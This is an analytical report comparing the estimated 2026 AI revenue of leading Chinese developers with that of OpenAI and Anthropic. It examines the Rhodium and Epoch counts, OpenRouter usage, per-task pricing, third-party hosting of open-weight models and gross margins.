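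A low multiple can reflect doubts about whether revenue will last. 虎嗅网 cites spending data from the payments company Ramp showing that the top 1% of customers provide 80% of business revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue comes from two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Customers that large have good reason to compare prices, and losing one would noticeably reduce revenue. Investors may therefore pay less for Anthropic's current revenue even if they expect it to grow quickly.

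Multiples also rise and fall with the stock market. Private investors paid high prices for Moonshot partly because of what its shares might fetch in a listing. The August valuations date from early in the STAR 50 index's 43% fall. DeepSeek plans to list on the STAR Market, and investors there could now value it at a much lower multiple even if their sales forecasts have not changed.

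## Epoch AI's later count: $11 billion against $105 billion

On October 6, 2026, less than three weeks after Rhodium Group's report, Epoch AI published a second count with nearly the same result. *How do Chinese AI companies make money?*, by Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho, estimates the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. The Chinese companies' figures, as Zhang summarizes them, add up to $11.0 billion. The count uses the same American figures as Rhodium, $40 billion and $65 billion, so the ratio is 10.5%.

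Wu and Ho's report is mainly about how Chinese firms earn money from AI, and the revenue count is a small part of it. They list five sources: consumer apps, access to models, custom work for companies and governments, license fees, and indirect income through cloud computing and advertising. The revenue figures don't cover all five equally, since those for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly reflect MaaS. In May, for example, Alibaba Cloud partnered with Tongji Hospital to train models for medical imaging and research. Any payment from the hospital for that work is probably missing from Alibaba's $2.4 billion, whereas a similar contract would count toward OpenAI's $40 billion.

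### Where the $11 billion figure comes from

EconoTimes reported on November 10 that six Chinese firms had an estimated $11 billion in annual revenue, against $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. It didn't say who made the estimate.

The estimate is almost certainly Epoch's. Rhodium counted seven companies, and its figures for the six that Epoch also counted total only $10.3 billion. EconoTimes also gives data for September 16 from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to many models, and Epoch's OpenRouter comparison ends on September 15. An October South China Morning Post article on Epoch's report, translated by the Russian site InoSMI, names the same six firms and gives the same ratio of one to ten. The article discloses that Alibaba owns the newspaper.

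The comparison was already old when EconoTimes published it, because the American figures dated from July and August. Six weeks before the EconoTimes article, Axios had reported that OpenAI's figure alone was close to $70 billion.

### How the two counts differ

| Company | Rhodium Group, September 17 | Epoch AI, October 6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion | none |
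| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion | none |
| Z.ai | $1.6 billion | $1.8 billion | +$0.2 billion |
| Moonshot AI | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | none |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion | $1.0 billion | +$0.5 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion | none |
| Kuaishou (Kling) | about $0.4 billion | not counted | −$0.4 billion |
| **Total** | **$10.7 billion** | **$11.0 billion** | **+$0.3 billion** |

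Differences between the two counts partly cancel out in the totals. Epoch's higher figures for DeepSeek and Z.ai add $0.7 billion, but Epoch leaves out Kuaishou, which offsets more than half of that. For the six companies in both counts, Epoch's total is 7% higher than Rhodium's. If Rhodium's figure for Z.ai was $1.8 billion, as China Money Network reported, DeepSeek is the only one of the six on which the counts differ.

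Both differences are probably due to timing, since DeepSeek raised its prices and Z.ai kept growing before Epoch's count. Epoch's higher figures are therefore not evidence that Rhodium's were wrong for July and August.

Kuaishou's absence has more to do with how Epoch chose its companies. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) had already covered the same six in June as the most notable Chinese AI companies. It used job descriptions to work out what the labs were building and what was holding them back, and revenue has little bearing on that question. Kling earned about as much in the spring as DeepSeek did in July, so a list of the top Chinese firms by revenue could easily have included it. Adding Kling at its second-quarter rate would raise Epoch's total to about $11.5 billion.

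### Why the agreement is weak confirmation

Epoch's estimate is far from independent of Rhodium's, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent counts would be. Four of Epoch's six Chinese figures, worth $8.2 billion of its $11.0 billion total, are identical to Rhodium's, as are both American figures.

Most of the figures had only one original source, such as MiniMax's results call. Neither Zhang nor the South China Morning Post mentions Rhodium in describing Epoch's report, so Wu and Ho may have gathered the figures themselves. But if ByteDance overstated its July revenue by $1 billion, Rhodium's and Epoch's totals are both $1 billion too high, whether or not Epoch used Rhodium's work.

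Of Epoch's figures, the one for Alibaba is the most likely to have come directly from Rhodium. Alibaba's chief executive gave the May figure, but the source of the later $2.4 billion is less clear, and Epoch and Rhodium may both have taken it from the same company statement.

Rhodium can't be the original source of the $105 billion American figure, because You and Bye had already published it for Epoch in August. They warned that the exact dates and amounts were so uncertain that calculations based on them "shouldn't be taken literally."

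A simple formula shows how little a second count adds when it shares the first one's errors. If two estimates have the same typical error $s$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error of their average is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

Averaging the two counts reduces the error by 29% if their errors are independent ($\rho=0$), but by less than 3% if the correlation is 0.9. The correlation between the Rhodium and Epoch errors is unknown, but it must be high because the counts share so many figures. Z.ai's half-year accounts and Anthropic's prospectus are much better checks.

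### How much the ratio changes

The table below shows the ratio recalculated with different companies, measures and dates. The $7.3 billion for Alibaba is its revenue from AI-related products, which includes some server rental. The $140 billion is the approximate combined rate for OpenAI and Anthropic in September.

| Calculation | Chinese total | US total | Chinese total as a share of US total |
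|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium's seven companies | $10.7 billion | $105 billion | 10.2% |
| Epoch's six companies | $11.0 billion | $105 billion | 10.5% |
| Epoch's six plus Kling | $11.5 billion | $105 billion | 11.0% |
| Rhodium's seven, Alibaba at $7.3 billion | $15.6 billion | $105 billion | 14.9% |
| Epoch's six, Alibaba at $7.3 billion | $15.9 billion | $105 billion | 15.1% |
| Rhodium's seven without ByteDance | $6.7 billion | $105 billion | 6.4% |
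| Epoch's six without ByteDance | $7.0 billion | $105 billion | 6.7% |
| Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax (Epoch's figures) | $4.6 billion | $105 billion | 4.4% |
| Epoch's six against US revenue in September | $11.0 billion | about $140 billion | 7.9% |

In every row, the two American companies earn more than six times as much as the Chinese group. OpenAI alone earns $40 billion, 2.5 times the largest Chinese total in the table. Counting Anthropic's revenue on a net basis would lower the American total to about $95 billion, but the largest Chinese total would still be only 17% of that. The Chinese companies would need $21 billion, almost twice Epoch's total for them, to reach a fifth of $105 billion.

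The one-tenth figure is less certain, since the share ranges from 4.4% to 15.1%. ByteDance leads, but Alibaba overtakes it if revenue includes server rental. DeepSeek is last of the six companies in Rhodium's count and level with Moonshot in Epoch's.

Removing ByteDance is a useful test because the company accounts for more than a third of either total and has published no breakdown of its $4 billion. But a total without ByteDance describes Chinese AI poorly, since ByteDance is the country's biggest seller of AI models. The row with only four companies is still a reasonable comparison, because those four mainly develop models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Among these specialists, American revenue is about 23 times Chinese revenue.

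The September row probably overstates the gap, because some of the Chinese figures are older. The Chinese total would have to be $14 billion, 27% above Epoch's, to reach a tenth of $140 billion. Huxiu's estimate of nearly $13 billion for early September would be 9.3% of $140 billion, so the ratio may have changed little over the summer, though both sides grew quickly.

### The companies that neither count includes

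Both reports compare a selection of Chinese developers with two American ones. Finance.ua's *Усі китайські ШІ-компанії разом заробляють у 10 разів менше за OpenAI* makes a claim about all Chinese AI companies, whose combined revenue neither Rhodium nor Epoch measured.

Three of the five most-used models on the OpenRouter marketplace in the week of October 5 to 11 came from Chinese companies that neither report includes. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) lists models from the phone maker Xiaomi in third place, StepFun in fourth and Tencent in fifth. Together they processed 28.6 trillion tokens, a third of the total for Chinese models on OpenRouter.

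A one-third share of the tokens on one marketplace doesn't imply a one-third share of revenue. StepFun, which makes the fourth most-used model, expected to earn only about $165 million in 2026. For the ratio to reach 15%, the companies missing from Epoch's list would need about $4.8 billion in combined annualized AI revenue, more than ByteDance's.

In *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, Osawa describes three big companies from other parts of China's tech industry that have started developing large language models, and compares them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash. Companies like these can use a model to improve a game, a phone or a delivery service without selling access to it, so a count of model revenue would miss them too.

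The omissions on the American side, which include Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX), are probably larger in dollars.

Including smaller American startups changes the comparison much less. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports an analysis by The Information in which OpenAI and Anthropic earned 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI startups. The other 32 shared roughly $9 billion. If the two leaders still had 89% in August, the whole group was earning about $118 billion, and Epoch's Chinese total was 9.3% of that. This overstates the effect, because some of these startups build products on other companies' models and pay those companies part of their revenue.

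You and Bye cite an estimate from the newsletter Exponential View that the whole generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June, excluding double-counted revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic were probably earning $80 billion to $90 billion at the time, so about half of the industry's revenue went to others, which suggests how much the large companies add. Epoch's $11 billion, although mostly from later months, would be about 6% of the worldwide total. But the industry estimate covers more than model sales, and a Chinese total on the same basis would also be higher than $11 billion.

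### A comparison with 2025

Comparing counts that cover different companies can be misleading, as an earlier ranking shows. In August 2025, the research firm Unique Research and the consultancy Tech Buzz China ranked the world's top 100 AI apps from private companies by annualized revenue. Only four Chinese companies made the list, with an estimated $447 million between them, according to The Star's *Chinese AI app startups lag behind US peers in making money* (2025). ForkLog gives the ranking's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic as $17 billion and $7 billion. The Chinese total was therefore 1.9% of those two companies' combined revenue.

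The 2025 ranking and Epoch's count have only ByteDance in common, so the apparent fivefold gain in 13 months, to Epoch's 10.5%, compares mostly different companies. The other three Chinese companies in the 2025 ranking were Glority, Plaud and Zuoyebang. Glority earned the most, $173 million, from products such as PictureThis, an app that identifies plants. The ranking left out Alibaba and Tencent because they are publicly traded. Its estimates came from internal models, and its $17 billion for OpenAI is well above the $13 billion that You and Bye give for the same month.

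Following the same companies over time shows the trend better. In January 2026, Z.ai was earning $74 million a year and MiniMax about $160 million. Moonshot had not yet reached $100 million, and DeepSeek had ended 2025 at about $12 million. Together the four were earning less than $350 million, a little over 1% of the $30 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning at the start of the year. In Epoch's count, the same four total $4.6 billion, which is 4.4% of $105 billion or 3.3% of September's $140 billion. The four have gained ground in relative terms, but the gap in dollars grew from about $30 billion to more than $100 billion.

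### How annualized revenue became revenue for 2025

On September 18, the Chinese-language service of the Russian state news agency Sputnik summarized CNBC's story on Rhodium's report. Sputnik's *美国人工智能公司的收入是中国竞争对手的数十倍* (2026) wrongly described the figures as Chinese developers' 2025 revenue. The figures were annualized from the summer of 2026, and the companies' actual 2025 revenue was far lower.

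| Company | Sputnik's figure for 2025 | Actual or reported revenue for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | $1.0 billion | $105 million |
| MiniMax | $800 million | $79 million |
| DeepSeek | $500 million | about $7 million |

Sputnik's figures are about ten times too high for Z.ai and MiniMax and about 70 times too high for DeepSeek. The $1 billion for Z.ai is lower than either figure attributed to Rhodium. It matches Z.ai's annualized revenue in early July, but it may be Moonshot's figure listed under Z.ai by mistake. EconoTimes made a milder version of the same mistake when it called Epoch's $11 billion "annual revenue" without explaining that most of it is extrapolated from a month or less.

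Sputnik says in its headline that American AI companies earn tens of times as much as their Chinese rivals, but its article puts the Chinese total at about 10% of the American one. The headline fits actual 2025 revenue better. OpenAI and Anthropic earned about $17.6 billion that year, about 43 times the $412 million or so earned by Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and ByteDance's MaaS business. Adding Alibaba, Moonshot and Kling would lower that multiple, but they would have needed combined revenue of more than $1.3 billion to bring it down to ten.

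## Usage, prices and margins: why wide use brings in little revenue

Chinese models process several times as many tokens as American ones on the OpenRouter marketplace, yet the seven Chinese developers earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. OpenRouter accounts for a very small part of American companies' sales, and its customers favor cheap models. Much of what these customers pay for Chinese models also goes to companies that didn't develop them.

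### What OpenRouter counts and what it leaves out

In the week from November 30 to December 6, 2026, OpenRouter handled 235 trillion tokens, according to 央广网's *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026). Seven of the ten most-used models were Chinese and accounted for 57.6% of all tokens, while the other three were American and accounted for 9.0%. The remaining third went to models outside the top ten, whose origin the ranking doesn't list. Even if all of those were American, Chinese models would still lead 58% to 42%.

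This lead is less than a year old. *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* (刘, 2026) reports that OpenRouter's list of leading models included no Chinese ones in the first week of December 2025, when total traffic was only 6.18 trillion tokens. Two DeepSeek models now account for 42% of the total. Shares also change quickly. A week earlier, the Chinese models in the top ten had a 65.8% share and the American ones 7.3%.

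American companies are slightly ahead by number of requests. Four American companies received 46.9% of text requests in the latest week, and four Chinese companies received 43.9%. DeepSeek's requests are longer, at roughly 40,000 tokens each, compared with about 24,000 for everyone else's. AI agents use many tokens because they reread long files and their own earlier steps as they work. They account for 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026).

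OpenRouter counts only the traffic that passes through it. As 刘 notes, that leaves out developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, models that companies run on their own machines, and consumer apps. The count therefore excludes Doubao and subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude. OpenRouter's weekly traffic equals about 31 hours of ByteDance's traffic at its June rate of 180 trillion tokens a day, which includes internal use.

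The US venture capital firm Menlo Ventures puts average prices at $0.13 per million tokens for open-weight models and $0.70 for closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, according to 凤凰网科技's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026). Roughly estimated, the latest week's OpenRouter tokens from the leading Chinese models would cost about $17.6 million at the open-weight price, and those from the American models $14.9 million at the closed price. The Chinese lead is more than six to one in tokens but only 1.2 to one in dollars. Over a year, the American total would be about $0.8 billion, less than 1% of the $105 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic earn, so OpenRouter usage can hardly show much about their revenue, whichever country's models lead there.

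American models do better in OpenRouter's own spending data than in this estimate. *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026) reports that coding accounted for 16.2% of all spending on the platform in the week of November 16 to 22. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of that money, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 10.1% and DeepSeek's most popular model 5.2%. Across all tasks, the DeepSeek model processed about nine times as many tokens as Opus that week.

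Menlo's survey of US businesses shows the same pattern outside OpenRouter. In September, the polling company Morning Consult questioned 400 people who together controlled more than $4 billion of AI spending. Open-weight models accounted for 19% of tokens but only 4% of spending on models, down from 6% a year earlier. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its figures call for some caution, but they are consistent with each other. If 19% of tokens cost $0.13 per million and the other 81% cost $0.70, the cheaper group accounts for 4.2% of spending.

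Chinese models receive 89% of the open-weight spending in the survey, but only about 3.6% of all spending on models. Some of what customers pay to use these models never reaches the companies that developed them.

### What a task costs

Rhodium Group compares prices by the cost of using a model to complete a standard task. Most Chinese frontier models cost $0.04 to $0.50 per task, while the top Claude models cost $2 to $4 and the most expensive GPT models $1 to $2. 虎嗅网 attributes the estimates to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and adds that the best few Chinese models cost $0.50 to $1. The Chinese figures include this year's price increases.

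Artificial Analysis runs every model on the same set of test problems and adds up the cost, which depends on both the number of tokens the model uses and the price of each token. The cost per task is presumably that total divided by the number of problems. Hexaware's *The Rate Card Stopped Predicting the Bill* describes an older test in which OpenAI's o1 produced 44 million tokens and cost $2,767, while GPT-4o produced 5.5 million on the same problems and cost $109. Most of o1's extra tokens were reasoning steps that the user never saw.

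The cost of a task is a fairer comparison than the price per token. A million output tokens cost $40 on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and $0.60 on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash outside peak hours, a 67-fold difference. But if the cheaper model needs three times as many tokens for the same task, the difference falls to about 22-fold.

Test problems may not resemble a company's ordinary work, though, and list prices leave out discounts and subscriptions. Cost per task also doesn't measure the quality of the answer. The ten highest-scoring models on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index in late November all came from outside China, and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked eleventh. Some of the price difference exists because customers will pay more for a better model.

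Suppose several developers each serve 100 million tasks a month at prices near the middle of these ranges.

| Type of model | Price per task | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Most Chinese frontier models | $0.25 | $0.3 billion |
| Best few Chinese models | $0.75 | $0.9 billion |
| Most expensive GPT models | $1.50 | $1.8 billion |
| Top Claude models | $3.00 | $3.6 billion |

A developer charging $3 earns 12 times as much as one charging $0.25 for the same number of tasks. That is a larger gap than the one between the American and Chinese revenue totals. The price ratio could be anywhere from 4 to 100, depending on which prices are chosen from the two ranges.

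More generally, the revenue gap is the product of three ratios:

$$\frac{R_{US}}{R_{CN}}=\frac{N_{US}}{N_{CN}}\times\frac{p_{US}}{p_{CN}}\times\frac{c_{US}}{c_{CN}}.$$

Here $R$ is the developers' revenue, $N$ the number of paid tasks, $p$ the average price per task, and $c$ the share of customers' payments that developers receive. In the example, if other companies served half of the Chinese developer's tasks and paid it nothing, $c_{CN}$ would be one half and the 12-fold gap would become 24-fold.

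The investment bank UBS gives a narrower price range, estimating that Chinese API prices are often 10% to 20% of foreign ones, according to TechNode's *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (2026). American prices would then be 5 to 10 times as high. A tenfold price difference would by itself produce almost exactly the gap in Rhodium's totals. With a fivefold difference, Chinese companies would also have to serve half as many paid tasks as American ones, or lose half of their customers' payments to other hosts, to produce the same gap.

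American companies also sell cheap models, which reduces the difference in average prices. In late July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its model for simple high-volume work, by 80% (Axios, *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero*, 2026). Comparing only the most expensive Claude models with typical Chinese ones therefore exaggerates how much more an average American customer pays.

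### How Z.ai lost most of the traffic for its own model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model and sell access to it. These third-party hosts usually pay the developer no license fee, according to Rhodium's report. Their prices have to cover the cost of running the model but not the cost of training it.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash shows how quickly this can happen. The model first appeared anonymously as Ox Alpha and got enthusiastic reviews from developers. Z.ai then confirmed that it had built the model and announced a price of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026).

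On August 26, Z.ai put the model on OpenRouter at a promotional half price and published its weights. Other hosts were offering it within hours. There were 12 a day later and 26 by September 15, eight of which charged less than Z.ai. Zhang, summarizing Epoch AI's report, writes that Z.ai's share of the model's tokens on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. Z.ai's daily tokens fell 70%, even though total use of the model grew 17%.

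These figures show that the other hosts took most of their new business from Z.ai. If the model initially processed 100 tokens, Z.ai served 88 of them and the other hosts 12. After 17% growth, the total was 117, of which Z.ai served about 26 and the others 91. The other hosts gained 79 tokens, and 62 of those, or nearly four-fifths, replaced tokens that Z.ai had been serving. Even if Z.ai had ended the promotion by then and doubled its price, its revenue from the model on OpenRouter would have fallen by about 40%.

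Epoch's analysis found that model developers keep a much smaller share of their model's tokens when they charge more than the cheapest host. But 18 of Z.ai's 26 competitors did not charge less than it did, so some customers may have left for faster or more reliable service. Moving is easy on OpenRouter because customers connect to a single API and can change models without rewriting their programs, as Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* explains. OpenRouter keeps about 5% of what customers spend.

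The case is weak evidence about Z.ai's total revenue. In the week of November 16 to 22, GLM-5.3-Flash processed 12.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter. If Z.ai still handled 22% of them at Menlo's average price for open-weight models, it would earn about $18 million a year from this traffic, roughly 1% of its annualized revenue in August. Z.ai's total sales were also growing fast while it lost the traffic.

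Fewer companies seem to compete to host larger models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and most companies don't have the hardware to run it. Willison (2026) wrote that on the day Moonshot released the weights, OpenRouter offered K3 from seven providers, most of them charging the same price as Moonshot. Moonshot's license also contains a condition that gives large hosts a legal reason to hesitate.

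Outside hosts sometimes make sales that the developer couldn't have made. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing weights lets a company spread its models when it lacks the hardware to serve every user. Moonshot was in that position in July, when it stopped accepting new subscribers. But Z.ai had been serving most of the GLM-5.3-Flash traffic that it lost, so the argument doesn't apply to that model.

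### What the 8% estimate for DeepSeek covers

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives about 8% of spending on its models, but Zhang's summary does not specify which spending this covers. It is very unlikely to cover all spending worldwide. With DeepSeek's annualized revenue at about $1 billion in September, an 8% share would mean that customers were spending $12.5 billion a year on its models, more than Rhodium's total for all seven Chinese developers.

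Menlo's survey makes such a large sum even less likely. According to 观察者网, Menlo puts all AI spending by US businesses in 2026 at $177 billion. Even if the 4% share for open-weight models applied to that entire amount, that share would be only $7.1 billion, and DeepSeek's 15% of it would be $1.1 billion. Customers elsewhere would have to spend more than $11 billion to make up the rest.

The 8% estimate more likely covers OpenRouter, which publishes usage by host and supplies the other evidence in that part of Epoch's report. At Menlo's average price, OpenRouter customers now spend roughly $670 million a year on DeepSeek's two leading models. DeepSeek's 8% share would be $54 million, or about 5% of its revenue, and the rest would come mainly from customers who use its API directly. The 8% figure is good evidence that DeepSeek loses most sales of its models on an open marketplace, but it would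 be a mistake to multiply its total revenue by twelve to estimate total demand for them.

Neither estimate includes the value of models that companies run themselves. 凤凰网科技 reports that Coinbase, the US cryptocurrency exchange, made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default models for its engineers and runs them on its own servers. Coinbase cut its AI spending by nearly half while its token use kept growing. Lindy, a San Francisco startup with 25 employees, reduced its computing bill by about 95% by moving from Claude to DeepSeek-V4, which it pays a host, Atlas Cloud, to run. In both cases, an American developer lost revenue and a Chinese developer gained little or none.

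### Why paying users don't explain much of the gap

Chinese apps don't seem unusually bad at turning users into customers. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax's consumer products averaged 27.6 million monthly users and had about 1.77 million paying users, or 6.4%. About 5% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users paid in 2025. Counting ChatGPT's users by month would raise the total and probably lower the percentage. The comparison is loose, because MiniMax's figure combines video and audio tools with the companion app Talkie, and people may be more willing to pay to make a video than to use a chatbot.

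The bigger difference is that each customer pays Chinese companies less. A standard plan for MiniMax's Hailuo video generator starts at about 55 yuan ($8), and a subscription to Z.ai's chatbot costs about 79 yuan ($12), according to Zhang. ChatGPT Plus starts at $20.

MiniMax earned far less per paying user than even its own subscription price. Its consumer products brought in about $37.9 million in those nine months, including $11.2 million from advertising in Talkie. The remaining $26.7 million is $15 per paying user for the whole period, less than the price of one month of ChatGPT Plus. Many customers must have made one small purchase or subscribed only briefly.

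Doubao, with about 380 million monthly users, has the most room to increase subscription revenue. In May, ByteDance tested plans at 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month, and some users feared that the company would make the free version worse. If 5% of Doubao's users paid the lowest price, subscriptions would bring in about $2.3 billion a year and increase Rhodium's total for Chinese companies by a fifth. This assumes that people used to a free app would be as likely to pay as ChatGPT's users.

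Free users also cost money to serve. OpenAI spent $3.9 billion a year running models for people who didn't pay, equal to about 30% of its 2025 revenue. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax kept only 4.7% of the revenue from its consumer products after direct costs, compared with 69.4% from its business for developers and companies.

### Why the gross margins differ so much

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service. For these companies, that cost is mainly computing. 凤凰网 reports Rhodium's company-wide estimates for four developers. Other estimates cover only API sales or different periods.

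| Company | Gross margin | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 65% | not given | whole company |
| OpenAI | 39% | first quarter of 2026 | whole company |
| DeepSeek | about 45% | July 2026 | whole company |
| DeepSeek | about 83% | to July 2026 | API |
| DeepSeek | 70% to 80% | not given | API for V4 models, Epoch's estimate |
| Z.ai | 41%, then 26% | 2025, then first half of 2026 | whole company |
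| Z.ai | 18.9%, then 24.6% | 2025, then first half of 2026 | API |
| MiniMax | 25%, then 18% | 2025, then first half of 2026 | whole company |

DeepSeek's 45% and 83% margins can both be right, because the first counts all direct costs and the second counts only the cost of serving API customers. Nearly all of DeepSeek's revenue comes from the API. For every $100 of revenue, an 83% margin means that serving API customers costs $17, while a 45% margin means that total direct costs are $55. The $38 difference presumably goes mostly to the free chatbot. The 82.9% in 张's report is almost certainly the same API figure before rounding.

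Epoch's figure of 70% to 80% is a separate estimate. Zhang attributes the high margin partly to efficient use of chips and partly to how much of its computing power DeepSeek devotes to training. Training costs don't count against gross margin, so misjudging how chips are divided between training and serving customers would change the estimated margin. These margins mostly predate the August 17 price increase. If prices doubled while costs stayed the same, an API margin of 83% would rise to more than 91%.

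DeepSeek's API margin is similar to Anthropic's, with both above 80%, 虎嗅网 reports. DeepSeek's low prices therefore don't mean that it loses money on each request. UBS estimates much lower margins for Chinese API providers, at 20% to 40%, and Z.ai's 24.6% is more typical than DeepSeek's.

Most of the fall in Z.ai's margin comes from a change in what it sells, not from a price war. Its installations on customers' machines, which had a 48.8% margin in 2025, shrank from nearly three-quarters of revenue to 13.5%. If the margin on installations had stayed at 48.8%, the company's overall margin would still have fallen from 41% to about 28%, close to the actual 26%. Over the same period, the margin on API sales rose by almost six percentage points.

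At MiniMax, by contrast, revenue moved away from consumer apps and toward developer and business sales, which had a 69.4% margin in 2025. That shift should have raised the overall margin to around 46%, but MiniMax reported 17.9%. If consumer products still had a 4.7% margin, the margin on business sales must have fallen to about 25%. Such a fall fits the sharp drop in MiniMax's revenue per token this year and is stronger evidence of pressure on prices than anything in Z.ai's accounts, although MiniMax may also have paid more for computing or changed how it classifies some costs.

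OpenAI's margin is lower than DeepSeek's company-wide figure despite much higher prices. It fell from 40% to 33% in 2025 before recovering to 39%, according to Dubach (2026) in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*. How companies account for free users could also affect the comparison. Computing for these users cost $3.9 billion, equal to about 30 percentage points of margin, so a company that records such costs as marketing would look far more profitable than one that counts them as direct costs.

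Earnings per task differ more than prices do because margins also differ. A 45% margin on a $0.25 task leaves about 11 cents. A 65% margin on a $3 task leaves $1.95, which is 17 times as much for 12 times the price. Developers pay for research out of what is left, but at MiniMax it covers very little of the cost. In the first half of 2026, the company made a gross profit of $20.8 million and spent $296.9 million on research and development.

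### What higher prices and revenue sharing have brought in

Of the responses so far, only the price increases at Z.ai and DeepSeek have clearly raised revenue. Z.ai's experience with GLM-5.3-Flash suggests a limit to this approach, since customers can switch to another host if a model is cheap to run. Z.ai was able to charge more when demand for its leading models exceeded the available computing power, but that shortage may not last.

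Moonshot has tried to charge the hosts instead. The Kimi K3 license sets a condition for companies that sell access to models as a service and whose total revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. Such a company "must enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" before using K3 commercially, according to the text that Willison quotes. The threshold counts all of the host's revenue, so Amazon would need an agreement before selling any access to K3.

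The license may be hard to enforce. US copyright law generally requires a human author, and courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights produced by automated training. Moonshot would also have to find out who is running K3 and how much they earn from it. Companies that use K3 only internally, as Coinbase uses K2.7, wouldn't have to pay.

In November, Moonshot was still in early talks to take up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3. 虎嗅网 wrote that the companies had not agreed on the percentage, access to data or how to audit token use. Z.ai has already signed agreements with cloud companies, but neither developer has published figures for its income from revenue sharing.

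Chinese cloud companies may have less to share with developers than American ones. Alibaba's cloud business had an adjusted operating margin of 10% in the first half of 2026, while the operating margins of Amazon's and Google's were 39% and 34%. A cloud company that keeps 10% of its sales as profit can't give up 30% of sales without raising prices or cutting costs. Rhodium also notes that payments from a Chinese cloud company to a Chinese developer only move existing revenue from one to the other. Money from foreign customers would add to the Chinese total, but would make developers more dependent on markets where they face political risk.

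Even a very successful agreement for Moonshot would do little to narrow the revenue gap with the United States. In Menlo's survey, Kimi receives 61% of US business spending on open-weight models. That share is worth at most $4.3 billion a year if open-weight models receive 4% of all AI spending. If all of it went through outside hosts and Moonshot collected 30%, Moonshot would earn another $1.3 billion. This would more than double its revenue from the August level, but Rhodium's Chinese total would rise only from 10.2% to 11.4% of the American total.
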